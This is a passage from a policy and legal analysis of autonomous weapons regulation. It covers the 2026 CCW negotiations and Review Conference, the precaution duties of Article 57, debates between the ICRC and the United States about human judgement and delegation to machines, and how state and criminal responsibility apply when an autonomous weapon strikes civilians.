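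The ICRC also tried to restore two details from earlier versions. One was a reference to the number of engagements, meaning how many times a weapon may strike before someone must authorise it again. The other would have limited autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and missiles. A bridge or a communications satellite becomes a target only through its location, purpose or use, and may have returned to civilian use since the operator last checked. This restriction would have excluded many more weapons than the measures under discussion, which may explain why it had already been removed.

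### What the agreed text supports

The elements end with provisions on responsibility and accountability, which were less contentious than those on control. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed the draft's recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines and that systems should operate within a responsible human chain of command. Human Rights Watch did not mention either point among the losses of the final week. Both repeat the 2019 principles almost word for word.

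| | 2019 | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans retain it; accountability cannot pass to machines | Responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines | Provisions on responsibility and accountability, with no reported retreat from 2019 |
| Judgement | "Essential" for compliance with the law | Human, and suited to the context | Human, and required for compliance |
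| Control | A human chain of command; other interaction left open | Human, and suited to the context | Required, but "human" no longer qualifies it directly |

The agreed text therefore clearly supports the responsibility claim. No state in these debates argued that a machine could be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) went further and argued that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control. Panama similarly argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. Many states that accept the responsibility claim do not accept that responsibility depends on such control.

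The elements partly support the judgement claim. States agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law, which is more than they had agreed about control in 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the view that international humanitarian law regulates only effects. But the elements do not clearly require a person to make each legal assessment. Israel can read them as satisfied by decisions made during design and planning, while the ICRC can read them as requiring users to foresee and limit the effects of every attack.

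Nothing in the text supports the claim that a person must make the final decision to use force. The elements concern weapons that engage targets without human intervention, and set conditions for using them, including limits on where and for how long they operate. Those limits would have little point if a person had to approve every strike.

### What disappeared in the last week

Human Rights Watch says that "certain states, including Russia and the United States", insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final version has a narrower legal scope and does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning group, but Austria gave a similar account. Austria's delegate complained to the Review Conference's Preparatory Committee of "important paragraphs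 deleted" and of changes, some of them fundamental, that a few unnamed delegations had proposed at the last minute, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The Chair himself made one of the cuts, deleting a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. He explained why on 3 September, in another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it is treaty language, he said, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He preferred to leave the matter for a future negotiation. The paragraph was one of four containing prohibitions that the ICRC had asked states to keep. Austria and Brazil regretted its loss but did not block the text.

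Other deletions came later. Armenia's delegate welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias in the revised draft of 3 September. But according to Human Rights Watch, the reference to reliability was gone when delegates adopted the report the following night. Switzerland had already warned that any further dilution could jeopardize the whole package. It is hard to trace who demanded which changes, because the Chair moved the paragraphs on the role of humans to an informal evening session.

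Some of the substance of the lost passage on predictability remained. The Chair said the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. An operator who understands a weapon's effects can roughly predict them, so the change may matter less for operators than for investigators, who need traceability to work out afterwards which sensor reading, software setting or order led to a strike.

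The removal of design and development from the elements leaves a more awkward gap. In 2019 states agreed to consider responsibility across the entire life cycle of a weapon, and to ensure accountability for developing it. The elements do not cancel those principles, and the Chair says some of the risk measures still apply at various stages of the life cycle. But several governments argue that people exercise much of their judgement over an autonomous weapon when they design it. If they are right, the text requires human judgement but does not cover the stage at which people exercise much of it.

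Earlier drafts had a broader legal scope, requiring compliance with applicable international law, "in particular IHL". Bangladesh wanted to keep this wording because the law on the use of force, state responsibility, human rights and international crimes may also apply. Israel feared that it would bring in obligations from other legal regimes. The United States proposed wording that the British delegate recognised from the CCW's preamble. The Chair then aligned the draft with the preamble, reasoning that all parties had already accepted its language. The preamble's recital on developing the law refers to "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

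Human Rights Watch takes the new wording to mean IHL alone, while the United Kingdom thought the preamble's formula would cover all relevant legal obligations. The British reading is closer to the words, because other branches of law can also apply during an armed conflict, but the wording is a poor fit for a weapon that fires outside one. The preamble gave the agreed text on autonomous weapons a phrase about which law applies, but nothing about human responsibility.

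Governments that opposed new rules had a reason to join the consensus anyway. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (Opinio Juris, 2026), published as the session opened, observed that Israel, Russia and the United States rejected a binding instrument but might share an interest with its supporters in agreeing on the elements. The General Assembly had begun to show that states could pursue the subject elsewhere, whereas any of those three governments can block a decision within the CCW. Russia told the Preparatory Committee that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and Turkey also wanted the work to stay in the Convention and remain non-binding.

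### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. Austria, among others, wanted much more than a continuation and argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW.

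The proposal had wide support. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. According to reports from the conference, around 100 states wanted binding rules. But the decision required consensus, and the plan failed because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

Russia also slowed the conference down. Diplomats said its objections over the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Because of the procedural disputes, the parties also never reviewed how states were implementing the Convention's existing rules, a matter separate from autonomous weapons.

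The parties agreed on a mandate for two more years. The GGE is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only allowed the group to formulate elements of a possible future instrument. But the parties avoided committing to negotiate a treaty, and a government that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028.

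News reports of the outcome described the new mandate but did not mention any endorsement of the elements. Russia, which had helped weaken the elements, had said in September that it hoped the conference would endorse them. Even if endorsed, they would have been only a political commitment, as the Guiding Principles have been since 2019. States can cite such a commitment against one another but cannot enforce it.

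Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same words, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She stressed that the possibility of such an instrument "is still open". The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity, and reminded them that 163 countries had supported a call for negotiations in a vote the month before in a General Assembly committee. Stop Killer Robots objected that the mandate sets no clear path to a binding agreement, according to the Ukrainian report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but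 could have been much worse.

Some observers and former military officers now think states should prepare to consider a process outside the CCW. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference did not launch negotiations. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way, after CCW members had agreed only to restrict the mines. A breakaway treaty could contain stricter rules on human control than any consensus text, since no opponent could veto it. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the governments that blocked negotiations in November would be unlikely to join.

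## Which decisions does the law of attack leave to a human?

The law of attack leaves people to decide what kinds of object they may attack, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether a weapon is reliable enough for where they want to use it. It does not clearly require a person to recognise each target. The main instructions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I are for "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers disagree about how much of the work those people may hand to a machine.

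### What the rules ask of an attacker

Suppose an officer is considering a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town, where the enemy may be storing shells.

The rule of distinction requires the officer to work out first whether the warehouse is a military objective. To qualify, the warehouse must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the enemy moved the shells out last night, the warehouse has probably become a civilian object again. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, the officer must presume that it is not.

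Proportionality requires the officer to compare the expected civilian harm with the anticipated "concrete and direct military advantage". Both are predictions, and they have no common unit. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as harm to patients if the blast cuts a hospital's power. The advantage depends on the wider campaign, since the shells matter more the day before an offensive than after a ceasefire.

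Precautions are the steps that make these judgements possible and reduce the harm. Article 57 contains six main duties.

| Duty | What someone has to find out or judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Whether it is a military objective that no rule protects | During planning and up to the attack |
| Choose weapons and methods | Which feasible option would harm civilians least | Before the attack |
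| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Before deciding to launch |
| Choose between targets | Which of several similarly useful targets endangers civilians least | Whenever there is a choice |
| Warn civilians | Whether the circumstances permit a warning | Before the attack |
| Cancel or suspend | Whether the target has turned out to be protected, or the harm excessive | Until the strike |

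Attackers only have to do what is feasible to verify their targets, meaning what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. As Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Protocol's negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. The British delegation thought this absolute duty unrealistic. An officer who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian building has therefore not broken the duty to verify.

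States disagree on how sure the officer must be that a target is lawful. Under the British military manual, a target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Engineers therefore have no agreed human standard to copy when they set the level of confidence at which an autonomous weapon will strike.

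At the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria took "those who plan or decide" to mean senior commanders. The more common reading today is broader. Under the British manual, the duties can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, provided that person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. Boulanin and colleagues found that participants in the GGE debate still disagreed about whether one commander must make the required judgements or several people may share them. Sharing seems hard to avoid, since headquarters already divide the work among intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders. With an autonomous weapon, the engineers who write the target profile also do some of this work.

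Article 57 provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" when the problem becomes apparent, but does not specify who must do this. On the wording alone, a weapon that aborts its own strike might therefore satisfy the duty. The ICRC accepts that such features help, but denies that installing one is enough to fulfil the user's duty to take all feasible precautions.

### Delegation and reliance

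The ICRC and the United States both hold that the law binds people, not weapons, but they disagree about what a person must know before switching a weapon on.

The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so only human decisions can put the law into effect. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether its target is a military objective, and must judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack.

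Because nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC concludes that people must make these assessments beforehand. It therefore treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The user's assessment must hold for the attack that actually happens, so approving the weapon in general or the mission in outline is not enough. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

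This is more demanding for some targets than for others. A weapon that listens for a particular type of military submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same model of truck full of fleeing civilians. People are harder still because, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one picking it up to shoot. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

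In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States accepted that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks with autonomous weapons. Its military manual separates legal determinations from factual ones. A weapon can make the factual determination that a signal matches its profile, and fire, without applying any law. The person who uses the weapon has to comply with the law, and may rely on the weapon's automatic functions to do so.

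Draft articles that the United States and six other states proposed to the GGE in 2023 require that reliance to be in good faith, in light of the information available, and consistent with due diligence. Whether it is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, the alternatives in customary military practice, and how urgent the situation is. The captain who switches on an automatic gun over an open sea has a good case for relying on it. An officer with a week to plan the warehouse strike and a drone to watch the building would have a much weaker case for leaving the identification to software.

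The United States also argues that automation can carry out human judgement. Its air force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but gets what any pilot would want. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because pilots practically always want to avoid the ground, whereas a commander's view of a strike might change because of something nobody foresaw when programming the weapon, such as a school bus stopping beside the target.

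Neither position would permit someone to activate a weapon without first judging its likely effects. They differ on how specific that judgement must be. The seven states' draft would forbid a commander to authorise a weapon's use if the commander has assessed that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. As the United States summarises it, the draft does not specify how closely that assessment must fit each strike. The ICRC wants the assessment to cover every strike.

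### A duty to exercise discretion

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the core objection to autonomous weapons is that technical limits prevent computers from exercising the human-level judgement that distinction requires. Better software could answer this objection more easily than it could answer the argument made by the Israeli law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti.

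In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) describe modern war as an exercise of executive power by states over individuals. In a 2014 version of the argument, they observed that most wars are now between states and non-state groups and have no clear limits in space or time. They think that if war resembles government in this way, basic principles of administrative law should apply to it, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. For example, an official who can cancel licences is normally expected to consider the case at hand and not just apply a rule that a colleague wrote months ago. On this view, soldiers have a similar duty throughout combat, and a programmed weapon cannot fulfil it. Even a weapon that never misidentified anyone would be applying an old decision to a person whom nobody had considered.

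*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia human rights law journal, reaches a related conclusion from the fact that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy cook carrying soup, but may also decide not to. The article treats this human capacity to show more restraint than the law requires as central to the regulation of war, and therefore objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do.

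One critic replies that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand military orders. The critic draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who analysed an order as a reason that excludes other reasons. A soldier who receives an order therefore does not have to weigh everything again, and needs to disobey only if the order is manifestly unlawful. This is a good objection to a duty of constant discretion for every soldier. It is weaker against a duty that rests somewhere in the chain of command, because the commander still had to exercise discretion in giving the order. The soldier must also still notice when an order is manifestly unlawful, for instance because the people in the target building have come out with their hands up, and a weapon would need some equivalent of that ability.

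The argument is also weak as an account of existing law because few states accept its conclusion. Sari considers the conclusion coherent but points out that the GGE's draft prohibited some autonomous weapons and regulated the rest, which would make no sense if all of them were already unlawful. Like the argument from dignity, this argument has less force when the target is an unattended radar.

### Verification in four parts

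Sari takes up one of the duties, target verification, and asks what it consists of. In his view, verifying a target means establishing its status from evidence, which takes at least four steps:

1. Gather information about the object and the military situation around it.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Characterise the object legally, by deciding whether it meets the definition of a military objective.
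4. Pick out the individual target, by confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier steps were about.

Sari disagrees with the ICRC because of the last step, which he calls individuation. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people and objects. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but an attacker can know that without knowing whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a lorry.

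Courts have read the law in a similar way. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the commander Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. His defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces had been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none.

NATO's procedure for planned attacks spreads the four steps over time. Analysts build a file on a possible target, and other staff check the sources. Legal advisers and commanders then use the file to decide whether the target is lawful, perhaps weeks before the attack. The crew that carries out the strike must still make a positive identification by matching an object on the ground to the file. The situation may have changed since the decision. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective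 once the unit has moved elsewhere.

The operator of an autonomous weapon cannot finish verifying the target at activation, because the weapon does not yet have an individual target. In Sari's analysis, the weapon has to do at least the last part of the verification, by determining that a particular object belongs to the category it was sent to attack.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies this analysis to two configurations based on real weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target. It flies to an area its operator has chosen and compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives onto the source, but it aborts the attack if the radar switches off before impact. The operator does not need to know where any radar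 is, or even whether the area contains one.

The second weapon is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. It has a camera and software that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like. As Rafael describes its use, the pilot chooses the target type and assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous use, in which an operator sends the bomb to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. The weapon then classifies what it sees, ranks the objects that qualify, follows the one it has chosen and checks the match again before it strikes.

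| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People build the signal library and choose the area; the weapon listens for radars | People define the categories and choose the area; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each signal against it | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests each object against features it has learned |
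| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon can change its own target profiles |
| Picking out the target | The weapon | The weapon, which may also choose between several candidates |

People make the legal characterisation for both weapons, but the SPICE-250 then has to do much more than the Harpy. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, which also define the category. It also strikes as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of the object it identified.

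The camera-guided weapon uses visual features as a proxy for the legal category. A long barrel on a tracked vehicle is good evidence of a self-propelled gun, but an excavator with its arm raised might look similar from above. The reliability of the classification depends on how well the learned features match the legal test. The weapon also has to track the selected vehicle until impact without confusing it with the one beside it.

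Sari also sees a problem if the weapon keeps learning after launch. A system that adjusts its own target profiles, or lowers the confidence it needs for a match, may in effect change the legal characterisation that people made. The ICRC would probably regard such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its users could no longer foresee when it would strike.

Even a weapon that recognised its targets perfectly could cause disproportionate civilian harm. The Harpy gets the same signal from a radar on a bare hill as from one beside a school. Sari argues that nobody can properly weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage until the weapon has selected a target, because both depend on what the target is and what surrounds it. The people who planned the attack are still bound by the proportionality rule, and he gives them three options. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person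 who makes the assessment, though this slows the attack. The weapon can make the assessment itself, which hardly anyone thinks current systems can do. Or engineers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, but this makes it much less useful and is difficult to do for civilian objects because there are so many.

### Testing Sari's case against the ICRC

This analysis is the basis for Sari's objection that the ICRC's position, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. To avoid that result, he would drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He argues that Article 57 specifies who must ensure verification, but not which tools they may use. He adds that the French version of the phrase, *ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque*, is not limited to natural persons. The French wording is weak evidence, because only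 humans planned attacks in 1977, when the text was adopted.

The ICRC can avoid the same result without giving up its claim, because a person can know something about an object without knowing which object it is. Suppose the officer launching a Harpy has good intelligence that every radar using a certain signal in a valley belongs to an enemy missile battery. The officer has then already determined that whichever radar the Harpy finds is a lawful target, because the general judgement covers each one.

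Sari could reply that the Harpy might still misread a signal, and that checking the signal is part of verification. But the ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks as long as a person has judged the machines good enough for the attack. Sari and the ICRC may be describing the same division of labour, in which the officer chooses the category of target and the weapon finds the radar. For Sari, matching a signal to the library is partly a legal task because it completes the verification that Article 57 requires, while the ICRC can call it a technical task because a person has already settled the legal question.

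Their disagreement matters in practice when no general judgement is available. For example, an officer cannot know in advance that every lorry on a road will be carrying soldiers when the weapon detects it. The ICRC would not allow an autonomous weapon to search for and attack such lorries. Sari would allow it if the weapon could verify each lorry to the standard the law requires of people, and if the military benefit of relying on it outweighed any likely harm to civilians. He thinks the duty to do everything feasible would normally require people to verify a target themselves if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine. Given this condition and his doubts about automating proportionality, his view probably permits few such attacks with today's weapons. It would permit more as the technology improves, whereas the ICRC's limits would stay the same.

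Sari's argument about timing is stronger. The ICRC wants users to complete their legal assessments when they activate the weapon. But it also holds that attackers must keep their information up to date until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It adds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. These positions are compatible if a supervisor can watch the weapon and stop it, which the ICRC also wants. For weapons that nobody can recall, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them. Until that mechanism acts, the user's original assessment has to remain correct without anyone checking it.

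Article 57 supports a limited form of the judgement claim. People must decide what may be attacked and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and they must have good grounds for trusting the weapon with whatever they leave to it. The text does not require them to perform every step of verification themselves, and it does not support the claim that a person must approve each strike. Whether an officer who trusted a weapon too readily is also guilty of a crime is a separate question.

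### How an advance judgement stays valid

In 2018, the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed a test on the ICRC's law and policy blog that falls between these positions. The treaty definition of an attack refers to "acts of violence" in the plural, so a person could approve several strikes as one attack, but an attack cannot go on for months. To judge whether it is lawful, the person needs enough information about the targets, the weapon and the surroundings, and the attack must have limits in time, space, targets and means. Beyond those limits, the person's judgement may no longer be valid.

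Each limit deals with a different way the judgement could go wrong. Restricting the weapon to military objectives by nature helps because their status is less likely to change after launch, though it still can. For example, the operator's own side might capture a tank, leaving no reason to destroy it.

A limited area lets the operator find out what is there besides the targets. An operator can check one valley, but not a whole province, for civilian radars and for houses close to likely targets. The weapon also has to stay inside the area, because the operator has not checked what is outside it.

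The longer a weapon searches for a target, the older the information behind the decision to attack becomes. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Over open sea that may be acceptable, but near a town it is long enough for a school to open or a column of refugees to arrive. Boulanin and colleagues treat it as an open legal question how far in advance someone may make the required assessments.

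The number of engagements matters partly because errors add up. If each strike has an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object, the chance of at least one error over 20 strikes is about 18 per cent. The military advantage of each strike may also shrink. Destroying the first radar might open a route for aircraft, while destroying the tenth might add almost nothing, so civilian harm that was proportionate for the first could be excessive for the tenth. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may consider the strikes together when they form part of one operation, such as an attack on an air-defence network. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. With a cap on the number of strikes, someone must reassess the situation before the weapon continues.

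The limits also depend on one another. A weapon that attacks only warships can reasonably search a larger area for longer than one that attacks vehicles on land, because there are fewer civilians at sea and fewer objects it could mistake for its target. A lorry may carry soldiers in the morning and flour in the afternoon, so even a short search for it on a single road may be too long.

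## Who answers when a machine's choice breaks the law?

The state that used the weapon is responsible for any violation, although states disagree about whether a pure accident counts as one. Civilians sometimes die without anyone having committed a war crime, because a person is guilty of one only if they meant to hit civilians, were practically certain they would or, on some readings of the law, knowingly took a serious risk of doing so.

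Under the 2019 Guiding Principles, accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not settle who, if anyone, is accountable instead. In its 2022 report, the GGE stressed more specifically that a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts, including those involving these weapons. But someone must first show that the act was wrongful, and the GGE's statement does not identify any person as responsible.

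Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon to spend half an hour searching farmland for self-propelled guns. In the army's tests over similar terrain, the weapon mistook about one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a gun. A drone has shown three farm vehicles in the area, and the commander follows the manual. One is a well-drilling lorry whose mast, folded flat along the roof, looks like a gun barrel from above. The weapon strikes the lorry and kills the driver.

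Suppose instead that the tests found that the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in five for a gun, and the commander read the report and launched anyway. If the mistakes are independent and the weapon passes over all three vehicles before it finds a real gun, the chance that it attacks one of them rises from 0.3 per cent to 49 per cent.

### The state

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these conditions in 2001 in articles that lawyers widely accept. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) confirms that the principle extends to wrongful acts involving artificial intelligence.

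Attribution is fairly easy when soldiers use the weapon. Armed forces are part of the state, and Additional Protocol I makes each party "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Under the Commission's articles, soldiers' acts are attributed to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

Some scholars doubt whether a state has acted when a machine chooses the target without human control. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which the strike might be an act of the weapon. Ford's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* suggests treating the weapon as an "entity" that the state has empowered to fight for it. Neither idea seems necessary in the farmland case, because the commander launched the weapon and that launch was an act of the state.

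It is harder to show that killing the driver breached an obligation. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) contrasts two governments' positions. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when the cause is a malfunction or an unexpected outcome. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because Switzerland also refers to unlawful acts, but Switzerland places more emphasis on state responsibility when a system malfunctions.

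Scholars similarly disagree about whether the ban on attacking civilians forbids the result itself or only a lack of care. Abhimanyu Jain, who studied how states have treated such cases, argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban. Gaeta and Bo lean towards the stricter view in *Introduction*, an essay that opens a journal issue on the subject. They point out that the ban has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take part in the fighting, but none for mistakes. They add that "error" is missing from the general list of circumstances that excuse a state's wrongful act.

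The point about exceptions is the better of the two. A state needs an excuse only if it has broken a rule, so the lack of an excuse doesn't help decide what the rule forbids. The state whose commander relied on good test results has probably not broken the law on Jain's view, but it has on the stricter view.

The state could plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. The plea would probably fail, because it is not available to a state that has assumed the risk, and a state whose army uses a weapon with a measured error rate has arguably done so.

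The disagreement about honest mistakes hardly matters when the commander ignored an error rate of one in five. The state failed to take feasible precautions, since the commander could have waited for the farm vehicles to leave or used a weapon that a person guides to its target. A reasonable commander would have done one or the other.

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make full reparation for the injury, but enforcement is weak. Ford suggests the International Court of Justice and domestic courts as possible venues for a claim, but expects problems of jurisdiction in both. The driver's family would usually depend on their own government to demand compensation for them.

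Another advantage of state responsibility is that nobody has to find a single culprit. Suppose a government tester copied the error rate wrongly, an instructor skipped the chapter on farmland, and the commander trusted the manual. Each mistake was modest, and perhaps none was a crime. But all three people work for the state, so their combined conduct may amount to a failure by the state to take precautions. Bo and colleagues call this a collective form of responsibility, concerned with the whole apparatus of the state.

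The conduct of a private company's engineers counts as the state's if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts their conduct as its own. Otherwise, a state that is party to Additional Protocol I may still be responsible for failing to review the weapon. Outsiders will find that failure difficult to prove, because states do not have to publish their reviews.

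### The person who launched the weapon

War crimes are serious violations of IHL for which courts can punish individuals. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that individual and state responsibility operate concurrently, so a soldier and a state both remain responsible even if the soldier is convicted or the state pays. Criminal responsibility is much narrower than state responsibility. A failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

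Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Under Additional Protocol I, the attacker must have acted "wilfully" and caused death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, even if the attack hurts no one. Its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

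The ICC's judges have changed their position on how certain the accused must have been of the consequences of their conduct. Greipl (2023) traces the rulings in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a pre-trial chamber held that it was enough to foresee a risk and accept it, which civil lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. In 2009, another chamber rejected this in the case of the politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and required "virtual certainty". Later judgments followed the stricter reading. In 2014, the judges who tried the militia leader Germain Katanga asked whether it was nearly impossible for the accused to foresee that the consequence would not occur. A minority of scholars still think that Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers some conscious risk-taking.

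Additional Protocol I, as usually interpreted, sets a lower threshold. The ICRC's commentary takes "wilfully" to include recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed, notably in Strugar's appeal and in the 2016 judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. Neither the commentary nor the tribunal included ordinary negligence.

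| What the commander thought | Wilful under Additional Protocol I? | Intentional under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Was virtually certain of hitting them | Yes | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Foresaw a serious risk and accepted it | Yes, according to the ICRC and the Yugoslavia tribunal | Probably not |
| Should have noticed the risk but did not | No | No |
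| Could not have foreseen it | No | No |

The commander who relied on good test results is innocent under both treaties. A one-in-a-thousand error rate means the commander knew of some risk, but every weapon carries some. In the case of the Croatian officer Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough for criminal responsibility.

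By contrast, a court that accepts recklessness could convict the commander who ignored the report, because that commander knew the weapon was about as likely as not to attack a farm vehicle and launched it anyway. The ICC would probably acquit, since a 49 per cent chance is far from virtual certainty. If the drone had shown 20 farm vehicles, the chance would have been about 99 per cent, and the ICC might convict too. Even then, the defence could argue that the commander directed the attack at guns. In 2008, ICC judges treated the crime as requiring direct intent, meaning that the attacker must have aimed at civilians.

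The same decision could therefore lead to a conviction in one court and an acquittal in another. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the ICC's threshold as increasingly unsuited to the complexity of autonomous operations.

Recklessness also requires that the accused saw the risk. A commander who did not read the test report may have been only negligent, and so less exposed to prosecution than one who did. Some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat such conduct as a disciplinary offence. Ford would also punish gross negligence, which he defines, following the jurist Antonio Cassese, as conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Launching an autonomous weapon without reading its test results might qualify.

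Armies can reduce this incentive to stay ignorant. Bo and colleagues report that experts suggested weapons manuals should draw on legal reviews, so that using a weapon outside its approved conditions would be evidence of what the user knew. Requiring commanders to sign for the test results would produce clearer evidence.

But documents cannot prove that a person understood a risk at the time. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article in which Marta Bo argues that even *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding a standard in most cases where people and machines work as a team. A prosecutor would have to prove that the user consciously accepted the danger, but autonomy changes what users perceive, so they may never do so.

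Prosecutors must also show that the accused caused the deaths. Ford compares a missile that destroys a civilian aircraft ten seconds after launch with an autonomous air-defence weapon activated in January that shoots down an airliner in April. The causal link is obvious for the missile, but for the air-defence weapon it depends on the programming, the tests and what the commander understood about the weapon's limits. A half-hour search is much closer to the missile case.

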